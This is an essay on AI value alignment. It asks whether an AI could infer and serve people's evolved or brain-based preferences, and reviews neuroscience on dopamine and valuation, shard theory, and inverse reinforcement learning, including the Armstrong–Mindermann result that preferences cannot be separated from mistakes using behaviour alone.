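Even if we could separate people's evolved wants from their learned ones, we would still need a reason to serve the evolved ones first. Some philosophers think their evolutionary origin is a reason to distrust them.

Dale and Saad illustrate this with a thought experiment based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* apply similar reasoning to values. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. On this view, having such a value gives us no reason to think it is correct.

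Some of these arguments apply to all values. As Dale and Saad describe it, Sharon Street argued in 2006 that knowing moral truths probably wouldn't have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched those truths. Other arguments apply only to some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution undermines egoistic values but not the value of caring impartially about everyone. Natural selection can easily explain why people favour themselves, but equal concern for strangers is much harder to explain this way, and people may have reached it by reasoning instead.

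Taylor, by contrast, doubts people who claim to be purely altruistic, because she thinks evolution has left everyone with some selfish wants. She may be right about what people want, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer may be right about which of those wants people have good reason to act on.

Dale and Saad call the status of debunking arguments extremely controversial. Some critics think the same reasoning would discredit too many of our other beliefs. Debunking also applies less easily to wants than to beliefs. If a pill made you want to visit Australia, you wouldn't be mistaken about anything and might book a flight. But the claim that an AI ought to serve a certain want can be mistaken, and the fact that the want evolved doesn't support that claim.

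One response to debunking, favoured by Street, is that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody thinks table manners are mistaken because different attitudes would have produced different ones. On this view, a value can count even if its history is accidental. But this reasoning applies to learned values as much as to evolved ones, so the Jain's non-violence would be as secure as his wish to avoid pain.

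Neither side of this debate therefore gives evolved wants an advantage over learned values. If a value is suspect because the process that produced it wasn't guided by what is right, then both kinds are suspect. If that history doesn't matter, it isn't a reason to doubt learned values.

One difference that could still matter is that other people often benefit from the values they teach. You would probably feel differently about your trip to Australia if you learned that an airline had slipped you the pill. Higher castes similarly gained when lower castes believed that they deserved their position. This is a good reason to examine values that serve the people who taught them, and it fits Taylor's worry that people end up serving someone else's purposes. But it is no reason to distrust a love of one's grandmother's cooking. Companies can also exploit evolved wants, as they do when they sell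 sweets.

An AI that discarded values because of their origins could also go too far. Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to reject prejudice against other species on the grounds that it stems from tribal instincts. The AI might then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. They think AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because one wrong change in a powerful system could be catastrophic. An AI that tried to remove everything a person had learned from others would need at least as much caution.

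Taylor acknowledges that serving evolved values means accepting the results of natural selection "in a 'might makes right' way", but she thinks this would be a problem only if we were looking for values that apply to every possible mind. Still, she doesn't judge human values purely by their origin. In the discussion under her 2023 essay, she said that most past civilisations had bad values by our standards and that it might be good to reverse some of the changes they caused. She added that other changes might be worth keeping, such as caring about distant people more than humans naturally would.

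## What in the brain could be the optimiser?

Taylor doesn't specify what the maximisers in the brain are, and several processes could fit her description. These processes don't all push towards the same outcomes, so an AI system that served one could work against another.

### Four candidates

The most basic candidate is the innate reward function, which treats things such as food, sex and some kinds of company as good, and injury and illness as bad. If this function determines a person's values, they don't include books or particular friends, because people have to learn to value those.

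Another candidate is the brain's *learned value estimates*, its predictions of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. A café where someone has often eaten well gets a high estimate, and so does the street that leads to it. In 2016 Kaj Sotala proposed a definition of human values for AI based on these estimates, in which values are mental representations that carry the estimates as feelings.

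A person's values could also be her *planning goals*, the outcomes she tries to reach when she thinks ahead.

*Shard theory*, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, proposes many separate drives, or shards, in place of a single optimiser. In their account, past rewards build up these shards, which together make up a person's values. Each shard becomes active in situations like those that produced it. A drive for juice, for example, makes a person favour plans that involve juice, mostly when juice is around.

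Suppose Daniel took cocaine most weekends for two years and gave it up three years ago, when his daughter was born. At a party an old friend offers him some, and he turns it down and goes home. His brother Ben, who has never tried cocaine, turns it down too.

| Candidate | What Ben values | What Daniel values |
|---|---|---|
| Innate reward function | Cocaine, though he has never had it | Cocaine |
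| Learned value estimates | Other things, since he has no experience of cocaine | Cocaine, especially near old friends and places |
| Planning goals | Staying off cocaine | Staying off cocaine, for his daughter's sake |
| Collection of drives | His family, his health and so on, with no drive for cocaine | Cocaine at parties, his daughter at home |

An AI that served the reward function would give both brothers cocaine. The table's assumption that the drug scores very highly may be too simple. *Reward Function Design* argues that the human reward function also includes innate drives related to morality and self-image. Drives of that kind, such as Byrnes's Approval Reward, could make the thought of taking cocaine unpleasant.

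### Dopamine and learned estimates

The best evidence that brains learn estimates of future reward comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In the standard model, a learner has an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward to come from each situation $s$. When she moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, the *reward prediction error* is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

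and she adds a fraction of this error to $V(s)$. The number $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

Say that juice worth 10 always follows a flash of light, and take $\gamma$ as 1. At first the juice is a surprise, so the error is 10 when it arrives. With practice the estimate for the light rises to 10, and the juice no longer causes an error. The light now causes one instead, because it comes without warning. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −10.

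In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that many dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one. These neurons fired less when an expected reward didn't come, and their firing didn't change when it did.

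A later experiment showed that dopamine can cause learning. If rats already know that one cue predicts a reward, they normally learn nothing about a second cue that appears alongside it, because the reward is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned about the second cue.

Learned estimates can diverge from the reward function that trained them. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the brain expected, so David Redish proposed in 2004 that the prediction error after a dose never falls to zero. Suppose each dose leaves an error of at least 5, and the brain adds a tenth of that error to its estimate. The estimate for a meal worth 10 stops at 10, but after 100 doses the estimate for cocaine is at least 50 and still rising. Researchers dispute this account of addiction. If it is right, Daniel's learned estimate for cocaine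 reflects the drug's direct effect on dopamine more than how rewarding the drug is.

Recent experiments also suggest that dopamine does more than track reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats tracks errors in predicting neutral cues, before the animals have any reason to care about them.

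Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine rose when a mouse made a movement that was unusual for that sound, but did not respond to whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Artificially activating this signal made the mice more likely to repeat what they had just done. If people have a similar mechanism, some of what they do every day serves no goal and continues because they did it the day before. Mina's nightly painting could partly be such a habit, though that wouldn't explain why she enjoys it.

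### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that an animal can want something without liking it, and the reverse. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do, and he used these expressions to measure liking. In 1998 he and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum. The rats no longer looked for food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips at sugar water as much as other rats did. Mutant mice with extra dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than normal mice but didn't show more signs of liking it.

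A want can even contradict what an animal has learned. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they shrank away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. They had never tasted salt in that condition, so the value they had learned for the lever should still have been negative.

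Berridge and Terry Robinson think addictive drugs make the brain's wanting system oversensitive, so that people crave a drug they may hardly enjoy. An AI that served Daniel's wanting might fetch him cocaine he would not like. An AI that served his liking would have no reason to fetch it, but might overlook anything he wants for reasons other than pleasure, such as being a reliable father.

### Habit against planning

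Researchers often use a two-stage game to separate habitual choices from planned ones. A player first picks one of two pictures, left or right. Each picture leads to its usual second stage 70 per cent of the time and to the other one 30 per cent of the time, as *The neurochemical substrates of habitual and goal-directed control* explains. For example, the left picture might usually lead to a green room and the right picture to a red room. In either room, the player picks between two new pictures that may pay out, with odds that slowly change.

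Suppose she picks left, lands in the red room against the odds, and wins. The habitual (or *model-free*) system doesn't use the odds of reaching each room, so it favours left because left came before a win. Planning (or *model-based* choice) favours right because right is more likely to lead back to the red room. If she thinks the best picture wins 70 per cent of the time in the red room and 40 per cent in the green, her chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 with right and 0.49 with left.

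Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that people's choices mixed habit and planning. Activity in the lower part of the striatum reflected both, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices, although the researchers had expected it to reflect only habitual learning. This makes it harder to treat habit and planning as two separate optimisers that an AI could consult one at a time.

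*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) gives little support to the idea that addiction is habit overpowering planning. In the game, people with alcohol use disorder put an average weight of 0.63 on planning, where 0 is pure habit and 1 is pure planning. Those with a severe disorder planned about as much as those with a mild one.

The game shows that two systems in one brain can favour different actions, but it is limited as evidence about values because habit and planning differ only in how they get the same money. Daniel's case is harder because his craving and his plans have different goals.

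### Neurons that track what something is worth

Taylor's maximisers need some way of scoring outcomes, and many neuroscientists think they have found one. In a series of experiments, monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is as happy with one drop of grape juice as with three drops of apple, it values grape three times as much. The experimenters looked for neurons whose activity varied with these values. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. One group tracked the value of one juice on offer, another tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and the third tracked which juice it chose.

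The signals change with the animal's needs. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys keep drinking, and the monkeys tired of some rewards faster than others. As their choices shifted, so did the neurons' responses. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that, in people, overlapping brain regions respond to money, smells, tastes and attractive faces, and that activity in one area tracks the rate at which a person trades money for a look at an attractive face.

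It is less clear that choices depend on these neurons. Electrically stimulating a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex can bias its choices. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the middle part of this region in rats and found no effect on the rats' choices between goods (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, 2018). They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The treatment did disrupt another task, so it was working. Still, several other regions also carry value signals and might take over when this one is switched off, and rats may differ from monkeys.

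### Does the brain compute values at all?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that brains may not normally choose by assigning each option a value on one common scale. Nobody needs such a scale to choose between an orange and a car, because a thirsty person takes the orange and someone who has to travel takes the car. For closer choices, people often use shortcuts, such as comparing flats on price and looking at size only if the prices are similar. These shortcuts can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of values fits those preferences, because A's value would have to be higher than itself.

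Learning from rewards doesn't require a score for each option either. In one well-known type of algorithm, a "critic" estimates how good the overall situation is, and an "actor" stores only tendencies to act. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor would perform perfectly, but anyone who read its weights as values would conclude that the fourth action is as worthless as the first.

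They cite an experiment in which people seem to have learned this way. Participants learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two others lost money less often. When they then had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to choose the one that sometimes lost money. It had been the right choice in its original pair, and participants had apparently learned to pick it without learning what it was worth.

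Hayden and Niv also doubt that the neurons in the juice experiments encode value. In a 1999 study, neurons responded weakly to a reward when a better one was available and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse, though other experiments found responses that didn't change with the alternative. Neurons like those in the 1999 study may register which option the animal prefers, after it has compared them. Or the neurons in the juice experiments may encode which juice is on offer, with some happening to fire most for the best one. Hayden and Niv propose showing an animal two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together and checking whether the neurons respond as they do to a single offer of 0.10 ml. They believed nobody had done this stricter test.

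*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) reports a different test, based on the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If someone prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, there should be a probability $p$ at which she is indifferent between $B$ for certain and a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 0.6 ml, 0.4 ml and 0.05 ml of juice, the gamble gives the same amount as $B$ on average when $p$ is about 0.64. The two monkeys in the study liked gambling, and generally became indifferent at a lower $p$ than the one that makes the average amounts equal.

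Neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, tracked each monkey's own taste for risk. After adjusting for neurons that fire less as value rises, the team found that neurons responded more weakly to a gamble than to the safe juice when the monkey preferred the safe juice, more strongly when it preferred the gamble, and similarly when it was indifferent. This is good evidence that something in the brain combines chance and amount roughly as the monkey's choices do. It doesn't establish that the brain contains an expected utility maximiser, because continuity is only one of the theory's four axioms, and people and animals often violate another, *independence*, which the theory needs in order to weight scores by their probabilities. One monkey's choices fitted a model with distorted probabilities better than they fitted expected utility.

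Sripada (2026) replies most directly to Hayden and Niv in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. He points out that an actor that stores only tendencies to act still learned them from a signal that added up food, safety and other rewards on one scale. The brain may therefore use a common scale when it learns, even if it doesn't when it chooses. Similarly, people who use shortcuts seem to learn which shortcut works in which situation. Sripada accepts that the evidence is not decisive.

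Sripada also concedes that standard expected utility theory can't accommodate one pattern of choice, which matters for Taylor. Suppose an employer is torn between Ann, who has the better personality, and Bob, who works harder, and picks each half the time. If a third candidate very like Ann applies, she and Ann split the choices that would have gone to Ann, while Bob still gets about half. Sripada explains this by the way attention moves between personality and work ethic as the employer builds up a judgement. The values he defends are ones the brain assembles during a decision, partly depending on the other options. Taylor needs only *approximate* maximisers, so this doesn't refute her. But an AI meant to serve the employer's underlying preference between Ann and Bob would have to decide which of the employer's choices were distorted.

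### Is the reward function a good thing to serve?

If values assembled on the spot are too unstable, the innate reward function may seem a better target for alignment. The philosopher Patrick Butlin assesses this option in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. His basic test is whether a life that scored highly by a person's reward function would be good for that person. He judges this against goods that philosophers have proposed: pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities. He also distrusts any target that would score life highly in Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which gives people pleasant experiences while they do nothing.

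Butlin finds some reasons for optimism. The reward function describes a person's most fundamental values, in the sense that she learns her other values from it, and these depend on her circumstances. A life high in reward would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering. If the social rewards require real relationships, it would also contain friends and family. Knowledge and achievement seem most likely to be missing. But psychologists have found that people explore, play and pursue goals for their own sake, and some researchers suggest this is partly because progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would include learning too.

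He then gives three reasons for doubt. The first concerns the boundary between the learner and its surroundings. In the standard theory, rewards reach the learner from outside, but an animal's brain has to produce the reward signal itself. The "learner" is therefore only part of the brain, and the rest counts as its surroundings. An electrode that triggered the signal would then give that part a perfect life. Cocaine has a similar but milder effect, which is why Daniel's case is awkward for this target.

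Butlin's next doubt is about pleasure. If pleasure simply is reward, any very pleasant life scores highly, including one in the Experience Machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among others. Nobody has settled which is right, but Berridge's experiments on rats suggest that pleasure and the pursuit of rewards are at least partly separate.

Finally, people may not have a single reward function. Most researchers accept that the brain learns values through several systems, and each might use a different reward function. This theory of learning may also be a poor model of how people choose, in which case they may have no reward function at all. Butlin concludes that there is some reason to think AI aligned with human reward functions would help people live well, but that these questions leave the matter very uncertain.

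### Shaped by reward without seeking it

Even if everyone has one reward function, perhaps no one is trying to maximise it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a learner without becoming its goal. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person mostly learns to seek pizza and friends.

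Some learning algorithms provably find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that the proofs rely on conditions, such as thorough exploration, that don't hold in real life. If they did, a person would eventually learn to seek out cocaine, even if she had to cross the world to get it. Ben has never tried it, so nothing has strengthened any thoughts of seeking it. He has come to care about other things, and he can foresee that addiction would make him neglect them. Turner thinks this is why most people who understand what a drug would do to them don't take it.

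The argument is limited because Turner developed it for algorithms that adjust tendencies to act but don't plan, and people do plan. He also accepts that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake and that many care about it a little. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. But the argument only requires Ben to care more about other things than about reward. If he does, the reward function helps to explain how he got his values, and serving it instead of those values would be a mistake.

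Shard theory develops this idea, and it describes Daniel well, since he wants cocaine at parties and hardly thinks of it at home. It explains his decision to leave less well. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) objects that the theory resembles conditioning and neglects "top-down" influences, which can make values less tied to particular situations. For example, Daniel may have resolved, as a father, never to use cocaine again, and he can apply that resolution at a party unlike any he has been to. A defender could call the resolution another shard, formed by thinking instead of by parties. But a shard that can apply everywhere and overrule the others starts to look like an ordinary planning goal.

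### Could an AI read the answer from the brain?

Some researchers hope to find the brain's objectives by measurement. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, includes a proposal to infer the brain's *loss functions*, the quantities that its learning works to reduce. Others have made a start on the simpler task of reading from the brain how much a person values an object in front of her.

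*Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023) describes epilepsy patients, with electrodes already in their brains, who repeatedly reported what snacks were worth to them in an auction. Activity at many sites rose with the value they reported. Activity at other sites in the orbitofrontal cortex also depended on the value of snacks the patients had seen earlier. Rich and Wallis could tell from recordings of monkeys' brains, more often than by chance, which of four levels of reward a picture stood for.

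These experiments identify value signals by comparing them with what people report or what animals choose. That makes it hard to use the brain to correct people's words and choices, a difficulty Hayden and Niv call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". A signal that always matches a person's choices adds nothing to them. If the signal sometimes differs, researchers have no other way to show that it is right and the choice wrong.

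Researchers may be able to get partly round this by learning what value looks like in Mina's brain from her choices between crisps and chocolate, which she has no reason to lie about, and then showing her a medical school and an art school. This would work only if her brain uses the same code for snacks and careers. If the neurons encode which snack is on offer, her snack choices won't help researchers learn how she values medicine. The test with two small offers of juice also matters here, because a code that adds up correctly for new combinations is more likely to carry over to new kinds of choice. Even then, a brief response to a picture of a hospital might show only what she feels at that moment, as a smoker's response to a cigarette does.

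### If the systems disagree

For the Mina who is lying to her parents, the candidate processes probably all lead her towards painting. She enjoys it, has found it rewarding for years, goes to the easel out of habit and plans for art school when she is alone. If so, it makes good sense to talk about her "optimiser's preferences", whichever process does the optimising.

In Daniel's case, an AI that went by whichever system wins would just be following his behaviour, and looking inside the brain was supposed to improve on that. Sripada thinks the brain chooses between the systems by estimating how useful each one's output is likely to be, given its past accuracy and how much time and effort it takes. If so, the winner can change with the circumstances, and Daniel might leave one party and give in at the next because he had to answer quickly.

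The AI could try to combine the systems instead. That requires a common scale, and a habit may contain only a tendency to say yes, with no score to add. Even if every system had a score, somebody would have to decide how much each should count. A craving that a drug has inflated shouldn't outweigh Daniel's daughter just because it is strong.

The remaining option is to pick one system. His planning goals are the natural choice, but mainly because they are the ones he would defend. That is a reason to follow what he endorses, whether or not a maximiser produces it. Choosing planning would also change what Taylor's proposal means for the Mina who believes in medicine and paints when she is tired. Her habits and enjoyment favour painting, but when she thinks ahead, she plans to become a doctor. An assistant that treated her planning as the optimiser and served it would put the paints away until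 Saturday.

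## Can a person's preferences be separated from their mistakes?

An AI system that can't read Mina's wants from her brain can still watch what she does and work backwards to the goals that would explain it. Cognitive scientists call this *inverse planning*, because ordinary planning goes from goals to actions. Taylor cites it as the kind of method her view needs, since it could reveal what people's optimisers aim at without relying on what they say. But people make mistakes, so an observer has to decide which of Mina's actions show what she wants and which show her failing to get it.

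### From actions to rewards

AI researchers mostly use a version called *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns how to act. The inverse method takes a record of situations and actions, usually with a model of how actions change situations, and returns a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible.

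Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had already been using very similar mathematics to study people's choices over time. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

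Drivers sometimes take a wrong turning, so the method needs some account of error. The usual one is *noisy rationality*. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward a person can expect from action $a$ in situation $s$, counting what is likely to follow. The probability that she takes that action is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}$$

The number $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If it is close to zero, she almost always takes the best option, and if it is very large, she chooses almost at random. In between, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

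Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, and Mina values an evening of painting at 2 and an evening of study at 1. She then paints with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73 per cent. An observer who sees her paint on 73 evenings out of 100 can take the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1, and infer that painting is worth about 1 more to her than studying. The observer learns only the difference, because values of 12 and 11 would fit just as well.

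Suppose the Mina who believes in medicine but paints when she is tired does so on 95 evenings out of 100. The same calculation gives a difference of 2.9, so the observer concludes that she strongly prefers painting. The formula assumes that errors are random, but hers all favor painting. Researchers have built models that allow for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and these help if the researchers already know which biases she has.

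### The bus to the paint shop

Even if someone never makes mistakes, their preferences are hard to infer from their behavior. Suppose Mina takes the bus to an art shop every Saturday. Presumably she wants paint, but her trips could look the same if she simply enjoyed the bus ride.

Ng and two colleagues described a whole family of rewards that behaviour can't tell apart. Let $h$ be any function that gives each situation a number. Whenever a person moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, change her reward by adding

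$$\gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $\gamma$ again makes later rewards count for less. She gains $\gamma h(s')$ when she reaches the new situation and loses $h(s')$ when she moves on, one step later. Because of the discount, the loss exactly cancels the gain. All that remains is $-h$ of the situation she started in, which she can't change, so the altered reward leads to the same behaviour. However much data researchers collect in one environment, they can't narrow the reward down further than this without extra assumptions, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

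A suitable $h$ shifts all the reward for having paint to boarding the number 12 bus. If the shop moves to the number 15 route, a model that rewards having paint predicts that Mina will change buses, while a model that rewards boarding the number 12 predicts that she will keep taking it to the old address.

Watching her after the shop moves would therefore settle the question. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The proof assumes that the model of how the person chooses is correct.

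Researchers who have data from only one environment often add a convention, such as assuming that doing nothing has a known reward. This always produces a single estimate of the person's reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) acknowledges that the estimate may not match her actual reward if the model of her behaviour is wrong.

### A planner and a reward

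More observation can't solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe. They model a person as a pair. Her reward function $R$ is what she wants. Her planner $p$ is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her reasoning, her biases and her forgetfulness. Applying the planner to the reward gives her *policy* $\pi$, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

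$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even if an AI knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, and so can predict everything she will do, it can't work out her reward function $R$ from $\pi$. The proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into $\pi$, namely the one that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it is given.

Suppose Mina's life consists of one evening, on which she can paint or study, and rewards run from −1 to 1. She paints. All of these pairs fit:

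| Planner | Reward for painting | Reward for studying | What an AI would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: paints whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She doesn't want anything |
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She wants exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She hates painting and always does the worst thing |
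| Weak-willed: takes the easier option when tired | 0.5 | 1 | She wants to study and needs help |

The weak-willed pair is the kind of explanation a friend might give. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate and show how to build them for any policy. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which implies that people never make mistakes. The anti-greedy pair reverses both the planner and the reward, so if it is used to explain all of a woman's behavior, the fact that she eats breakfast and looks before crossing the road implies that she wants to starve and be run over.

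Seeing more of Mina's evenings doesn't help separate her preferences from her mistakes. If she studies on Saturday, when she is rested, the weak-willed planner explains it well. But the greedy pair can explain it too, if we assume that she wants to paint when she is tired and to study when she isn't.

An AI can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Suppose it clears Mina's evenings for painting. If painting is worth −1 to her and studying is worth 1, its loss is 2, the largest possible. If it chose by tossing a coin, its average loss would be 1, whichever activity she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that generalises this. Whatever the AI does, its loss will be at least half of the worst possible loss under at least one of the rewards it can't rule out.

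### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule favours the degenerate pairs. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits Mina can get her policy by applying the planner to the reward. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
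2. A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few more lines, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does, then pick the highest reward". It is therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. A reasonable pair must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how bad each one is. Her policy doesn't contain this information, so a reasonable pair is probably longer.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more lines. Every reasonable pair therefore has an opposite that is about as simple, fits equally well and implies that she wants the reverse.

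Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for Mina's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, the degenerate pairs take 1,000,100 and the reasonable pair takes 1,010,000. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a theory's weight for every extra bit. The reasonable pair would then have almost no weight.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's mistakes would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake.

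Someone with Taylor's view could reject this step. If a real maximiser in Mina's brain produces her behaviour, the shortest program for her policy might describe that maximiser and its flaws, and the true pair would then need almost no extra information. This is plausible, but it would only make the true pair about as simple as the degenerate ones, and the opposite of the true pair would still be just as simple.

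Complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has a very short program. But to do this on purpose, they would already have to know which pair was true.

### What a normative assumption adds

People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

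In the social security number experiment, the participants' behaviour is consistent with wanting to pay an amount that resembles their own number. We call this a bias because that would be a very strange preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* can't by themselves establish what *ought* to be. The comparison is only partly right. Whether Mina wants to be a doctor is a fact about her, and we can learn it without a moral theory. But calling her evenings of painting a mistake requires a standard for how she should have spent them.

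A normative assumption can be quite weak. For example, an AI might assume that people's judgements about themselves and those they know well are usually roughly right. Nobody who knows Mina thinks she hates painting, so that assumption would be enough to reject the anti-greedy pair.

Mina's statements are useful only if the AI makes an assumption of this kind. Saying "I want to study" is also an action, and an anti-greedy planner would make her say the opposite of what she wants. If the AI assumes that she is usually truthful about her aims when her parents can't find out, then her request for a timetable and her annoyance with herself the next morning are evidence for the weak-willed pair and against the greedy one. The assumption is reasonable for many topics, as the research on surveys suggests. But it uses people's statements to work out their hidden preferences, and Taylor turned to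 hidden preferences because she didn't trust the statements.

Brain data could also help by showing which processes produce the behaviour. If it showed that Mina's choices depend on how much she expects to enjoy each option, her planner wouldn't be indifferent. But the data wouldn't show whether a process is a want or a fault. However well researchers understood Daniel's craving for cocaine, they would still have to decide which one it is.

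### What the newer methods assume

Research from 2025 and 2026 leaves the theorem standing, but it shows more precisely what various assumptions allow an observer to learn.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards from the behaviour of several people who all act imperfectly. The researcher specifies a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover the right rewards even if nobody in the group behaves almost optimally, provided the group's behaviour varies enough in the right ways.

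The method's conclusions depend heavily on the declared limits. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the limit for Mina is 0.2. Since she paints, studying can be worth at most 0.2 more to her than painting. If the limit is 2, her behaviour rules out nothing. The method doesn't learn the limits from behaviour, and the proof assumes that they don't exclude the true reward. A limit of 0.2 would be wrong for the Mina who believes in medicine, because studying is worth much more to her than painting. A reward function that scores everything equally also passes every test, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to avoid choosing it.

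Another approach is to learn how people behave when their goals are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers know the rewards or can label them. An AI could then learn to infer rewards from behaviour on new tasks. For instance, Mina might play a game for money on several evenings so that the AI could learn how tiredness affects her choices.

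When someone's goals are known, their choices can also reveal their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve, which was possible because the players obviously wanted to win. Applying this approach to Mina's career assumes that she makes the same sorts of mistakes about careers as she does in games. Her career also can't be one of the labelled examples unless someone already knows what she wants or asks her.

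Some people are still finding out what they like, including the Mina who has misjudged medicine. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film service whose user is still exploring different genres. They compare two assumptions about such a learner:

- **Her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero.** An observer can then learn which option is best for her, simply by guessing that it is the one she chose last. But no method can guarantee to learn how much she likes it or how she ranks the others. A viewer who settles on thrillers may never show whether she prefers musicals to westerns.
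- **She is noisily rational, and her estimates of what she likes become accurate.** How often she picks each genre then shows how much she likes it, so the observer can learn her whole scale of values, apart from its zero point.

The same viewing history can therefore support very different conclusions. Both models also assume that the viewer has a fixed reward function and is only discovering it, so neither describes her if watching thrillers gives her a taste for them.

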